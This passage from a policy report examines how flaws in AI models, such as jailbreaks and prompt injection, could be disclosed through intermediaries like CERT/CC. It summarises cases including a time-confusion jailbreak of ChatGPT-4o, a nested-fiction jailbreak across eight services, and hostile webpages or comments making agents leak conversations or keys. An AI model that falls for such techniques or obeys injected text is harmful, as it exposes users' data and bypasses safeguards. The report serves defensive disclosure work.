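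Wider adoption would solve the problem of finding an address, and messages would be less likely to bounce because the owner chose the address. It wouldn't make the owner believe the message or act on it. Stock and colleagues suggest that owners might trust notices from a service they had signed up for. They point to an experiment in which Google notified owners of hijacked sites through Search Console, where the owners had already registered, and about 80% of the sites were cleaned up. The figure would probably be lower for the kind of report Open Bug Bounty sends, because an XSS flaw is less urgent than malware on a site.

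### What carries over to AI developers

Widely used AI models come from a few developers whose names are public, so an intermediary could look up a contact at each one by hand in an afternoon, without scanning a register of domain names. Reports of flaws in these models would mostly avoid the problem of finding a contact, which is where the website experiments lost most of their notices.

The closest comparison to AI developers in these experiments is the group of XSS flaws on the 10,000 most visited sites, whose owners were mostly large organisations. When Stock and colleagues wrote to standard addresses, somebody opened the report for 20% of the sites. Once opened, reports sent to these addresses led to a repair nearly two-fifths of the time, compared with less than a fifth for reports sent to the WHOIS contact. Stock and colleagues suspect that in a large firm the person who registered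 the domain is far removed from the engineers. A jailbreak report sent to an AI developer's customer support desk could fail for the same reason, and a published address wouldn't prevent this unless somebody with authority over the model reads the mail.

Receiving a notice also does not make people willing to act on it. The national teams are the clearest example, since nearly all of them answered but half apparently did nothing more. Some AI developers have left reports unanswered too. A better address may help if nobody opened the email, but a developer that has read the report and disagrees with it needs a reason to change its mind. In Germany the most effective reason was a fine, which would work on AI developers only where a law makes them liable for the reported behaviour.

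The experiments' method carries over only partly to AI models, because a dozen developers are too few to learn much from by randomly assigning them to groups. A research team could instead collect 100 jailbreaks for one model, report a random half to the developer, and test all 100 every week. The unreported half would matter as much as the control group did for WordPress, because developers update their models for many reasons and a jailbreak can stop working even if nobody reported it. Fixing the reported jailbreaks might also stop some of the unreported ones, which would make reporting look less effective than it was. Stock and colleagues had the same problem in 2016, when an administrator they had told about one site also repaired several others.

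## Why a flaw in an AI model is harder to verify and close than a flaw in a website

An intermediary reporting a flaw in a widely used AI model can easily find the developer, whereas most notices to website owners got lost before anyone read them. The rest of its work is harder. It has to verify the flaw, work out whose flaw it is, rate its severity, notify the right people, confirm any repair and publish without doing more harm than good. The same quick test can verify an XSS flaw and later confirm its repair, but model flaws rarely allow such a test.

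Suppose the teapot shop adds a chatbot that answers questions about orders. The shop rents the model from an AI developer, and a small web agency wrote the software that connects the model to the shop's order records. A finder discovers that a certain message sometimes makes the chatbot reveal another customer's address.

### Verifying a flaw that works one time in ten

Open Bug Bounty's alert-box test gives the same result every time until the owner changes the page. (A careless repair might block only the test input and miss a variant, but a complete repair exists, which is to make the site treat everything in the search box as plain text.)

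A chatbot usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same message can succeed on one try and fail on the next. If each independent try succeeds with probability p, the chance that n tries all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, an intermediary must reduce that figure to 5% or less. When p is 10%, this takes 29 tries, because 28 leave a 5.2% chance of seeing no success and 29 leave 4.7%.

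| Success rate per try | Tries needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once | Chance of seeing nothing in ten tries | Chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 35% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 59 | 60% | 99% |
| 1% | 299 | 90% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 99% | 10% |

If a flaw works 10% of the time, an intermediary that gave up after ten failed tries would reject about a third of valid reports. It also couldn't safely dismiss flaws that work less often, because an attacker can keep trying.

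Finders can also overstate a flaw without meaning to. Suppose a finder tries 200 different messages ten times each, and every message has a 1% chance of working on each try. There is a 57% chance that at least one message will work two or more times out of ten, and the finder might then report that it works at least 20% of the time. The intermediary can guard against this by running fresh tries. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, count this need for statistical validity as one of the two main differences between model flaws and software vulnerabilities. They point out that everyone expects a spam filter to miss some emails, so a report of one missed email is of little use, but a report of an easy way to get any email past the filter is valuable.

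Somebody also has to judge each answer. An alert box either appears or it doesn't, but the shop's chatbot might invent an address. Only the shop can check the address against its order records, so the intermediary would need the owner's help to verify the flaw, and the owner may not reply. A jailbreak that produces dangerous instructions raises a similar problem, because the intermediary needs an expert to judge whether the instructions would work.

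### Confirming the repair

Suppose the shop's flaw worked in 10% of tries, the developer updates the model, and the intermediary then fails 29 times in a row. The true rate could still be as high as about 10%, since at 9.8% there is a one in twenty chance of 29 straight failures. The failures are good evidence that something has changed, but they don't establish that the flaw is gone. If the update had only cut the rate to 2%, the intermediary would still fail 29 times in a row 56% of the time, and an attacker with 100 tries would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

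To show with 95% confidence that an attack succeeds no more than 1% of the time, a tester needs 299 failed attempts in a row, and no number of failures can show that it never succeeds. Errors in judging the answers make this harder. If the judge, whether a person or a program, wrongly counts 2% of harmless answers as successes, 299 attempts on a perfectly repaired model will produce about six apparent successes.

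Often the developer announces no repair to check. Cattell and colleagues observe that most consumer models run on the developer's servers, that users can't tell which version they are using, and that nobody can reproduce a flaw once the developer fixes it. If the developer changes the model before the intermediary tests the report, the finder's saved conversation may be the only evidence that the flaw existed. A developer could also fix a flaw quietly and deny it existed, or a routine update could remove it by accident.

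A later update could also bring the flaw back. Cattell and colleagues therefore want the reporting system to keep the sample inputs and retest them periodically. This is sensible but laborious, since weekly rounds of 299 tries over a 90-day grace period add up to almost 3,900. The developer might also mistake the tester for an attacker and close the account. An intermediary would need a safe harbour, meaning a promise by the developer not to take legal action against good-faith testers or restrict their accounts. A developer that ignores reports is unlikely to have offered one.

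The developer may also sell the same model in several forms, such as a chat app and a programming interface, and other firms build it into products with their own instructions and filters. A flaw may work in one product but not in another, and testing them all takes more work and creates more chances for error. Suppose a flaw works 10% of the time in each of a dozen products, and the intermediary tries it 29 times in each. The intermediary has a 44% chance of missing the flaw in at least one product and wrongly leaving that firm off its list.

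CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues in *Securing AI* that some systems adapt to each user, so a flaw might exist in only one person's version. It also finds that patches for machine learning flaws often fix them only partly, and that they can be expensive or make the system perform worse. Developers may therefore be unable or unwilling to patch, and CSET compares such systems to old software that its maker no longer supports, whose users have to protect themselves.

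A partial repair still helps on a hosted service, because an attacker who needs 100 tries instead of ten leaves more activity for the developer to detect. It helps less if anyone can download the model, because the developer can't monitor or change the copies.

### Whose flaw it is, and how severe

A website flaw belongs to whoever runs the site, but the chatbot's flaw could belong to the AI developer, whose model followed the instructions in the message; the agency, whose software let the model read every customer's records; or the shop, which put the chatbot online.

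Before chatbots were in wide use, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues at CERT/CC and the institute that houses it asked what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE identifiers (*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, 2020). They first imagined giving identifiers to training methods such as gradient descent, which trains a model by adjusting it in small steps to reduce its errors. CERT/CC had already published a vulnerability note on how attackers can fool classifiers trained this way, but no vendor owns the method, whose basic form for training neural networks dates from the late 1980s.

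They then imagined giving identifiers to individual trained models, which at least have makers and versions. Their example was a T-shirt whose printed pattern hides the wearer from software that detects people in images. They identified two widely available models as probably vulnerable, but found that tracking all the other versions and derivatives would be difficult. Under either scheme, an intermediary wouldn't know whom to notify, because nobody keeps a list of which products use which methods or models, and firms rarely reveal this.

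Whether a model's behaviour counts as a flaw may depend on what its developer promised. Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the "intent and scope" of the model's design, as described in the developer's documentation. They contrast Meta's Llama 2, which came with extensive documentation, with a model from the French developer Mistral that had very little because Mistral meant others to build on it. The same behaviour could be a flaw in Llama 2 but not in the Mistral model. This definition is fair to developers, but it gives an advantage to those who promise less. Cattell and colleagues would partly correct for this by adding common uses to a model's scope and sending disputes to an independent panel.

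Severity ratings fit models badly. The standard scoring system, CVSS, rates a flaw from 0 to 10 on factors such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network and what damage would follow in a reasonable worst case. Spring and colleagues scored the gradient descent flaw. An attacker could exploit it remotely, without an account or any action by the user, and in a bad case could make a self-driving car crash, so it scored 10.0. They doubted that this score was reasonable and thought the scoring system was probably at fault. A method or model has so many possible uses that one of them will nearly always be dangerous, so almost every model flaw would be rated critical.

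CVSS also does not include an attack's success rate. It rates attack complexity only as low or high, so messages that work 10% and 0.1% of the time could receive the same score. CVSS scores would therefore be of little use to an intermediary deciding which reports to handle first.

Spring and colleagues suggested that a specialised response team for machine learning could supply the expertise that ordinary analysts lack. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*, their institute, which houses CERT/CC, decided in the summer of 2023 that AI urgently needed such a team to develop procedures for handling incidents and coordinate the response. If that institute thought it had to develop new procedures, a volunteer platform could hardly handle reports of AI flaws with the procedures it uses for XSS.

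Security researchers usually warn the vendor before publishing, but Spring and colleagues described researchers who attack machine learning models as working with "zero notification", meaning that they published their results without telling anyone who made or used the affected system. Spring and colleagues thought the two customs would almost certainly conflict. Some AI researchers have since adopted the 90-day deadline.

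### Which AI flaws can get a CVE identifier

A CVE identifier gives a flaw a public record that the owner doesn't control. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, forbid an authority to decide whether a flaw qualifies for an identifier based on the type of technology alone, and name artificial intelligence as an example. An authority therefore can't reject a report just because it concerns a model.

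The flaw must still have a security impact, such as giving an attacker more access, making a system less available or breaking a security policy in some other way. The flaw in the shop's chatbot clearly meets this requirement, since it lets a stranger obtain a customer's address. A jailbreak that makes a chatbot write insults probably does not meet it. A jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon is hard to classify, because the rules leave open whether a developer's policy on what its model should refuse is a *security* policy.

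Another CVE Program rule applies even more directly to jailbreaks. Authorities should not treat the ability to get around "inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation techniques" as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. A developer could argue that its safety filter is such a technique. The 2024 edition of the rules had a different exception, for a product that explicitly claimed to detect a particular pattern and failed to. A finder could have used that exception against a developer that made such a claim about its filter. Under the newer wording, the finder has to show that the filter hardly works or has a specific implementation flaw, which is harder to do from outside.

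Other rules favour the finder. Authorities should assign an identifier whether or not a repair exists. If an authority can't decide after an honest effort whether an issue is a vulnerability, it should assign one anyway so that people can discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue. A record can identify the affected product by dates as well as versions, which suits a model whose developer doesn't announce updates. The 2024 edition also had a label for flaws in products available only as hosted services.

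An owner that is a numbering authority gets the first chance to assign a flaw an identifier, but it can't always block one. If the flaw is already public, and the owner refuses or doesn't reply within 72 hours, a supervising body called a Root must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If it is, the Root has another authority number it within a further 72 hours. An owner also loses its first chance if it accepts requests only on terms that restrict publication. This matters for finders who can reach a developer only through a reward programme with a confidentiality clause.

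The rules are weaker for flaws that are still secret. If the owner decides that no vulnerability exists, the finder has to start a dispute. If the owner stays silent, there is no 72-hour limit, only a duty to respond in a timely manner. Unfortunately, a finder facing an uncooperative developer may therefore get a faster decision by publishing first. A developer that repairs a flaw quietly and never intends to publish it generally must not assign an identifier, so such repairs do not appear in the catalogue.

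NVIDIA, a chip maker that also publishes AI models and software, thinks models should almost never receive identifiers. Its *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* compares a model to a database. When an attacker tricks a website into revealing its database, the website is at fault for passing on the attacker's commands, and the database has worked as designed. Similarly, NVIDIA argues, a model that answers a jailbreak is applying its training, and the application around it has failed to control what goes into the model. The one likely exception is a model that somebody has poisoned during training so that a hidden trigger changes its behaviour.

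The comparison works well for the teapot shop, because the agency could have given the model access to only the logged-in customer's records, and then no message could have extracted anyone else's address. It works less well for a developer's own chat app. The developer both trained the model and runs the app, so moving the identifier from the model to the app still leaves the developer responsible.

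NVIDIA also assumes that identifiers are for "discrete, fixable weaknesses". The CVE Program's own rules are broader, but many practitioners share the assumption. Spring and colleagues concluded that the gradient descent flaw strictly deserved an identifier under the rules at the time, yet several CERT/CC analysts preferred to list it as a general category of weakness. Many organisations require their staff to repair every flaw that has an identifier, and this one had no patch to install. Spring and colleagues made no firm recommendation. *Securing AI* suggests a way past the disagreement by asking that disclosures emphasise ways of limiting the damage more than patches, though organisations would have to change their repair rules to match.

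Transferable flaws also raise the question of how many identifiers to assign. Products that share vulnerable code get one identifier between them. If the problem lies in a function or specification that several products use, they share one identifier when it cannot be used securely and get one each when it can. The number for a transferable flaw therefore depends on whether anyone knows how to build a model that resists the attack.

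Other proposals would put AI flaws in a separate database. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) calls for a global one, on the grounds that CVE and similar systems suit static flaws in code. The existing AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) separates a vulnerability, which is a general way in which a model fails, from a report, which is one documented example or measurement of that failure. This suits flaws that come and go, because several reports can support one vulnerability, and a measurement made in March remains accurate for March even if the developer changes the model in April. But Cattell and colleagues note that AVID offers neither coordinated disclosure nor a way for vendors to reply, so it couldn't replace an intermediary.

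### Publishing a flaw that nobody can fully repair

A deadline is useful mainly because some owners repair their flaws to avoid publication. The argument against publishing a flaw that the developer can't repair is that the threat achieves nothing, and publication gives attackers a method that works for as long as the model is in service. If the flaw is transferable, they can also use it on other developers' models, including those of developers who were never notified. In the earlier illustration, users lost 10 a day while a flaw was secret and 100 a day after someone published the details. Without a repair, the loss stays at 100 a day.

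The first reply is that other people can act even if the developer can't. CSET recommends that disclosures go to users and security managers as well as vendors, because users and managers will have to make more of the security decisions. For the T-shirt, Spring and colleagues suggest infrared cameras or a rule about clothing. They add that an organisation that learns how vulnerable a system is may decide it no longer needs the system. The teapot shop could stop its chatbot from reading order records. *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, a Stanford working paper, finds that too many organisations adopting AI are unaware of its vulnerabilities, so some of them would learn something new from a warning.

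The second reply is that attackers often already know about the flaw. Anyone with an account can experiment on a chatbot, and finding a jailbreak doesn't require access to its code. When researchers publish a method without notifying the owner, an intermediary that keeps the same method secret protects nobody.

Suppose publishing a flaw raises losses from 10 a day to 100. The people who read the warning must then prevent 90% of the attacks to break even. If attackers already knew enough to cause losses of 50 a day before publication, and losses still rose to 100, preventing half would be enough. Nobody has measured these figures for model flaws, and they surely differ from flaw to flaw.

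The benefits of publishing a flaw's details also depend on who gets hurt. If a flaw in a shop's chatbot harms the shop's customers, the shop can protect them once it knows. A jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon harms strangers, and the user of the model is the attacker, so warning users protects nobody. Other developers and firms that build on the model can add filters, but they could learn of the flaw privately. The case for publishing the details is therefore much stronger for flaws that endanger a model's users than for flaws that its users exploit.

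An intermediary can also publish a warning without the message that triggers the flaw. Such a warning gives an attacker much less information about a model than about a small website. Spring and colleagues took it as known in 2020 that every trained model was vulnerable to an attacker who understood its defences, so an attacker learns little from the news that a particular chatbot has a jailbreak. The warning could still give firms the affected products, the measured success rate and ways to limit the damage.

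CSET would object to leaving out the message. It asks for more working demonstrations in disclosures, because systems differ so much that an organisation may be unable to tell whether its own is affected without trying the attack. It also considers these demonstrations less dangerous than those for ordinary software, since attacks on machine learning tend to be brittle and often fail. That second argument is now weak for chatbots. CSET's examples of practical obstacles include changing light and redundant sensors, which don't hinder an attacker who can paste text into a chat window and try again.

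The intermediary could instead give the message privately to firms that use the model, as CERT/CC already does with some information before publication. Those firms could then test their own products, but more people could leak the message, and the firms would have an unfair advantage over those that didn't receive it. The public also couldn't check a developer's claim to have repaired the flaw, so the intermediary would itself have to keep testing the message and publish its success rate after each update.

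## Cases in which AI model flaws were published through a third party

CERT/CC has published two notes on jailbreaks of AI models that developers run as online services. In both cases it warned developers privately and then published without needing their agreement, as it does for ordinary software. It also recorded the date of each warning, so outsiders can check how much notice a developer had. They can also check whether the developer replied publicly.

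### ChatGPT-4o, January 2025

In November 2024 an independent researcher, David Kuszmar, found that he could get past the refusals of OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o by confusing it about the historical period under discussion. *Time Bandit ChatGPT jailbreak bypasses safeguards on sensitive topics* (2025), an article on the security news site BleepingComputer, describes his attempts to report the flaw. OpenAI referred him to its reward programme on Bugcrowd, but he thought the flaw too sensitive to share with another company. He contacted the FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, but got no help. In December BleepingComputer contacted OpenAI on his behalf, got no reply and sent him to CERT/CC.

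CERT/CC was able to notify OpenAI on 16 December 2024, according to its vulnerability note VU#733789, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025). It published the note 45 days later, on 30 January 2025.

CERT/CC also reproduced the jailbreak several times in a row. ChatGPT deleted the testers' message for breaching its usage policies, then answered it anyway. One version of the attack didn't require an account. CERT/CC gives no success rate, but if "several" means four, a flaw that worked in fewer than 47% of tries would succeed every time in less than 5% of such tests. This flaw was therefore much easier to verify than a chatbot flaw that works one time in ten.

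The repair is harder to assess. CERT/CC writes that OpenAI "has mitigated" the flaw, but doesn't describe what OpenAI changed or mention a second test. It also quotes a spokesperson who thanks the finder and promises continued work on robustness. BleepingComputer tried the jailbreak again shortly before publication and found that it still worked, although ChatGPT was deleting some of the prompts. CERT/CC had seen the same deletions in its own tests while the jailbreak was working, so they aren't evidence of a repair.

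CERT/CC gave Kuszmar a way to reach OpenAI, a date after which the flaw would be public, and credit in an official record. It's much less clear that the deadline made OpenAI act, because a journalist was asking questions at the same time and BleepingComputer published its article alongside CERT/CC's note.

OpenAI could fairly object that Kuszmar declined the channel it offered him, its Bugcrowd programme. But the programme's rules excluded jailbreaks when it opened in 2023, and Bugcrowd forbids disclosure in reward programmes by default. If he had used it, he might well have learned that his report was out of scope, and he might also have had to keep the flaw secret.

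### Eight services and seven notices, April 2025

Three months later, CERT/CC took on a flaw with many owners. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), numbered VU#667211, covers two jailbreaks that worked with almost identical wording on several developers' models. Kuszmar's, called "Inception", relies on nested fiction. Jacob Liddle's relies on asking a model about its own refusals. (CERT/CC misspells Kuszmar's name in this note, which is unfortunate when credit is much of a finder's reward.)

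CERT/CC names eight services as affected by Inception: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral AI. It names the same services for Liddle's jailbreak, except Meta AI. Together these are 15 claims that a jailbreak works on a particular service. CERT/CC doesn't say here that its own staff reproduced the results, although it did in the ChatGPT-4o note. It also doesn't give the number of tries or the model versions, so a developer would have little published information with which to contest any of the 15 claims.

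The table combines the vendor records of both notes.

| Developer | Notified | Published | Days of notice | Recorded status | Recorded statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT-4o note) | 16 December 2024 | 30 January 2025 | 45 | Unknown | None, though the text quotes a spokesperson |
| Anthropic | 6 March 2025 | 25 April 2025 | 50 | Unknown | None |
| DeepSeek | 6 March 2025 | 25 April 2025 | 50 | Not affected by Inception; unknown for Liddle's jailbreak | Yes, dated 27 March |
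| Google | 6 March 2025 | 25 April 2025 | 50 | Unknown | None |
| Mistral AI | 6 March 2025 | 25 April 2025 | 50 | Unknown | None |
| OpenAI | 6 March 2025 | 25 April 2025 | 50 | Unknown | None |
| Meta | 18 March 2025 | 25 April 2025 | 38 | Unknown | None |
| X | 8 April 2025 | 25 April 2025 | 17 | Unknown | None |
| Microsoft | No record | 25 April 2025 | No record | No record | No record |

CERT/CC notified five developers on 6 March and published 50 days later, five days more than its usual 45. X, which offered Grok, had only 17 days. Giving X the full 45 days would have delayed publication to 23 May, and each further developer found to share the flaw would have delayed it again. A single date for everyone prevents such delays, but the developer that CERT/CC contacts last loses most of its grace period. X controls the service, so it could probably have added a filter in 17 days, but it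 could hardly have retrained and tested a model.

CERT/CC names Microsoft's Copilot as affected by both jailbreaks but has no record of notifying Microsoft. Copilot was built largely on OpenAI's models, so CERT/CC may have thought that telling OpenAI was enough, or it may have contacted Microsoft without recording it. If Microsoft got no warning, it learned of the jailbreaks when the public did. Telling only OpenAI would have been a poor substitute for telling Microsoft, because OpenAI's fix might not have worked in Copilot.

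### DeepSeek's reply

DeepSeek answered after three weeks. In the statement CERT/CC posted, the company says the report describes a "traditional jailbreak attack", not "an architectural-level vulnerability". It adds that the "internal parameters" and "system prompt" in the example were hallucinations, made up by the model, and that no real information had leaked. It promises to keep improving the model's protection.

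In its published note, CERT/CC does not claim that parameters or a system prompt (the hidden instructions a developer gives a model) leaked. DeepSeek was probably responding to an example in the private report, and CERT/CC may have left the claim out because DeepSeek had rebutted it. If so, the grace period served one of its purposes by improving the note.

DeepSeek didn't deny the jailbreak. Yet its status for Inception is "Not Affected", while CERT/CC's text lists DeepSeek among the services on which Inception works. Vendors probably choose their own status, which CERT/CC posts even if it disagrees, as it does with their statements. Nothing on the page marks the disagreement.

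The disagreement is more harmful in the machine-readable version of CERT/CC's note. That file describes Inception as a jailbreak of services "including Gemini, ChatGPT, and DeepSeek", but it gives a status for only one vendor, listing DeepSeek as known not to be affected. A company whose software collects such files automatically would learn that one product was safe and nothing about the other seven. DeepSeek, which disputed the report, therefore has a better label than developers that may have fixed their services without filing a statement.

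A developer that can prove a CERT/CC note wrong can ask for it to be withdrawn, which is a stronger remedy than a statement. CERT/CC's database lists one retraction in March 2026 and another in October 2026, neither about an AI model.

### What "Unknown" means

CERT/CC explains in its machine-readable files that it supports only two statuses, known to be affected and known not to be affected. Its web pages show "Unknown" when it has recorded neither.

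CERT/CC lists the service as affected in the text of the same note, so the label "Unknown" does not seem to express doubt about whether the jailbreak works there. The label also doesn't always mean that the developer never replied, even when it appears with the line "We have not received a statement from the vendor". In the ChatGPT-4o note, both appear in OpenAI's record a few lines below a statement from OpenAI's spokesperson. BleepingComputer printed nearly the same statement, so OpenAI may have sent it out as a press response and never entered it in CERT/CC's system.

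A developer marked "Unknown" may never have read the notice, or it may have read it and done nothing, repaired the flaw quietly, or discussed it with CERT/CC without filing anything. The label covers all of these cases, but the differences between them are important for judging whether a deadline works on AI developers.

CERT/CC writes in its April note that "various affected vendors" have provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreak. The page includes only DeepSeek's statement, which doesn't announce any specific change. Other developers may have replied by email and asked CERT/CC not to quote them. But readers can't tell which services changed, so a customer choosing between Claude and Gemini in May 2025 couldn't have learned from the note which was safer.

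The two notes involved eight notices. OpenAI evidently responded to the first. If "various" means at least two, then at least two of the seven developers notified about the April jailbreaks also responded, so between three and eight of the notices drew a reply. CERT/CC could easily narrow this range by adding a third status for vendors that have acknowledged a report but made no public statement. It could have done so when it revised the ChatGPT-4o note on 27 July 2026, eighteen months after publication, but its file from that date still contains no status for OpenAI.

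Neither note lists a CVE identifier, so security tools that track flaws only by these identifiers would have missed both. CERT/CC may have doubted that a jailbreak qualifies for one, and it describes the two April jailbreaks as "of low severity on their own".

### Other notes on AI software in 2025 and 2026

Of about 140 notes counted in CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Notes Database* from January 2025 to October 2026, 20 have titles that concern AI software. The count omits some notes from the spring and summer of 2026. Only the two jailbreak notes, whose vendor records are in the table above, are about how a large developer's hosted model behaves. A note from November 2025 concerns weak guardrails in applications built on language models, a problem that belongs to the firms that build the applications as much as to the model's developer.

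The other 17 are about flaws in the code around a model. These flaws are in programs for running models, building agents or connecting a model to a company's documents, such as CrewAI, LibreChat, MLflow and Bisheng. Each program has an owner and version numbers, and its flaws can usually be repaired completely, so CERT/CC can handle them much as it has handled flaws in other software since 2000.

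Five of the 17 notes are about SGLang, a program for running language models on servers. CERT/CC published these five between March and July 2026. Two of them, published four months apart, describe the same unsafe way of loading saved data in different parts of the program. The maintainers evidently didn't remove that weakness everywhere after the March note. A deadline pressures an owner to repair the reported flaw, but not to look for others like it.

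The clearest case of an uncooperative owner is CERT/CC's *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026). MS-Agent is a framework for building AI agents, and hostile text in a chat or another outside source could make it run commands on the computer where it was installed. CERT/CC received no patch or statement during coordination and published anyway on 2 March. Publication was useful even without a fix because people who had installed MS-Agent could stop using it or isolate it from anything valuable, whereas the January 2025 note gave ChatGPT-4o users no comparable way to protect themselves.

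CERT/CC has shown that it can publish a jailbreak without the developer's consent, but it appears not to have done so again for about eighteen months. None of its titles since April 2025 mentions a jailbreak of a named developer's model. Finders are still discovering jailbreaks, but CERT/CC may be declining the reports as minor, as its policy allows, or finders may be taking them elsewhere. CERT/CC may also have decided that there are too many jailbreaks to treat one at a time, which would fit the general note of November 2025.

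### Finders who gave notice and published themselves

A finder can also set a deadline without any intermediary. In the best-known case, a team from Google DeepMind and several universities discovered in July 2023 that a simple input could make ChatGPT abandon its usual style and reproduce text it had memorised from its training data, including some people's contact details. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues report in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) that they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages with about $200 of queries.

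"Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models" appeared on 28 November 2023, 90 days after the researchers told OpenAI about the flaw on 30 August. An accompanying blog post distinguished between patching an exploit and repairing the vulnerability behind it. A developer can quickly block a particular input, but the model still contains the memorised text, and another input may extract it. CERT/CC's phrase "has mitigated" does not make clear which of the two OpenAI had done.

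The team didn't need CERT/CC to draw attention to its paper, even if OpenAI never answered, because its members worked for a competitor of OpenAI and for well-known universities. They could also verify their own result by matching ChatGPT's output against a large collection of text from the internet. An intermediary is most useful to finders like Kuszmar, who had the same kind of finding and was about as patient, but had no institution behind him and spent weeks looking for someone who would take his report.

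Finders who publish flaws themselves are also the only source for much of what happened. In November 2026, the security firm NebuSec showed that a malicious webpage could extract private conversations from Muse, Meta's AI agent, without the user approving anything, according to The Hacker News' *Prompt Injection*. NebuSec says Muse's team has since fixed every weakness it described. A security firm would risk its reputation and gain little by inventing a repair, but it has a commercial interest in the publicity, and nobody independent has to retest the agent before the announcement.

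### Payment without a public advisory

Some owners pay for a report of a flaw but don't tell their users about it. In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan, working with researchers at Johns Hopkins University, published *Comment and Control*. The paper described how hostile text in the comments on a software project could make AI programming agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub reveal secret keys. By Guan's account, all three companies paid him, in amounts from $100 to $1,337, and none issued a CVE identifier or a public advisory.

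This is one side's account, but a company could easily disprove the part about advisories by pointing to one, which makes that part more credible than most complaints by finders. It is harder for outsiders to know whether the companies warned some customers privately, or why they set the rewards where they did.

Guan's objection was about users who stay on an old version. People install agents of this kind in their own projects and may pin them to a particular version, so a fix doesn't reach everyone at once as it does on a hosted service. Without an advisory, those users have no reason to update and no way to learn that someone else might already have their keys. The case for a public notice is therefore about as strong as for ordinary software.

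Guan published his findings despite being paid. But a blog post is a poor replacement for an advisory, because security tools don't use it and it may not specify every affected version. Guan or another finder in this position could take the flaw to CERT/CC, which had published its note on MS-Agent only the month before. The rewards may make this less likely, because a finder who hopes for more work from the same companies has a reason not to go to an outside body, even if the contract allows it.

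### How developers limit outside reports

When OpenAI opened its reward programme in April 2023, it said that model safety problems don't fit well in such a programme because they aren't discrete bugs that it can fix directly. It asked finders to report them through a separate form. DeepSeek made a similar distinction two years later, when it acknowledged a jailbreak but denied having a vulnerability.

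There are good reasons for the distinction. A programme that pays for each bug has to decide whether two reports describe the same one, and a jailbreak can have thousands of rewordings. Paying for each would encourage people to submit new wordings of the same jailbreak. Blocking jailbreaks can also make a model less useful, because a model that refuses more dangerous requests usually refuses more harmless ones too. OpenAI's spokesperson alluded to this in the ChatGPT-4o note by mentioning the models' "usefulness and task performance". A developer may therefore reasonably decide not to fix a mild jailbreak.

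But these reasons not to pay for a jailbreak or repair it don't justify leaving the finder without an answer. If the only channel with response times and a named contact excludes jailbreaks, someone who finds a serious one has to submit it as general feedback. A developer could continue to exclude jailbreaks from payment but promise to acknowledge reports of them and give a decision by a certain date.

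Confidentiality terms are another obstacle to publication. In 2025 OpenAI invited finders to apply to test the biological safeguards of its ChatGPT agent, and offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a set of forbidden questions. Participants had to sign a confidentiality agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and their findings. Secrecy is easier to justify in this case than in almost any other, because a published prompt might help someone make a biological weapon.

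The agreement covers more than the prompt. If findings are confidential, the public may never learn whether anyone succeeded, how long it took or whether the developer fixed the safeguard. An intermediary could publish those facts without the prompt, but a finder who has already signed the agreement can't share them with an intermediary.

Finders who sign no agreement with a developer are still bound by the terms of service, which they accept when they open an account. These terms commonly forbid users to get around safeguards, and testing for jailbreaks consists mostly of doing that. The main penalty is account suspension. When the artist Reid Southen posted evidence in late 2023 that Midjourney's image generator could reproduce frames from films, Midjourney banned his account. He and Gary Marcus describe this in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (2024). The case was about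 copyright, but a company could do the same to someone who tests for security flaws.

Suspending an intermediary's account can also stop its tests. CERT/CC could reproduce one version of the ChatGPT-4o jailbreak without logging in, but needed an account for the other.

Developers have a good reason to suspend accounts automatically, since a finder and a criminal send the same messages. If a developer spared everyone who claimed to be doing research, criminals would claim it too. So any exemption needs a way to tell them apart before an account is suspended, or a quick way to reverse a mistaken suspension.

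### Safe harbours and copyright law

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues made the main proposal for such an exemption in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). They argue that developers' terms and enforcement discourage good-faith research because researchers fear losing their accounts or being sued. Some developers run access programmes for selected researchers, but Longpre and colleagues consider these an inadequate substitute, partly because the developer chooses who takes part.

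"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" divides the safe harbour into a legal promise not to sue and a technical promise not to suspend accounts. Both cover researchers who act in good faith and follow the developer's disclosure policy. To deal with people who only pose as researchers, a developer could let universities or other independent bodies vet researchers beforehand, or explain each suspension and hear appeals. Vetting would protect known academics best, so someone like Kuszmar would have to rely on appeals.

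Before the proposal was published, OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and academic work on model safety, although Longpre and colleagues thought the boundaries were still unclear.

Researchers also asked the US government for protection. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking technical locks on copyrighted works, and every three years the US Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions. In October 2024 the Office declined to recommend an exemption for research into bias and trustworthiness in generative AI. It accepted that the research was valuable, but found that the obstacles researchers described, such as suspended accounts and restrictive terms, came from the companies' control of their own platforms and not from the ban on breaking locks.

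The decision left researchers without an exemption, but the reasoning is partly good news for them because it suggests that this law seldom obstructs their work. It also means an exemption wouldn't have helped much. The Copyright Office can't make a company reopen an account, so anyone who wants protection against account closures has to get it from the developer or from new legislation.

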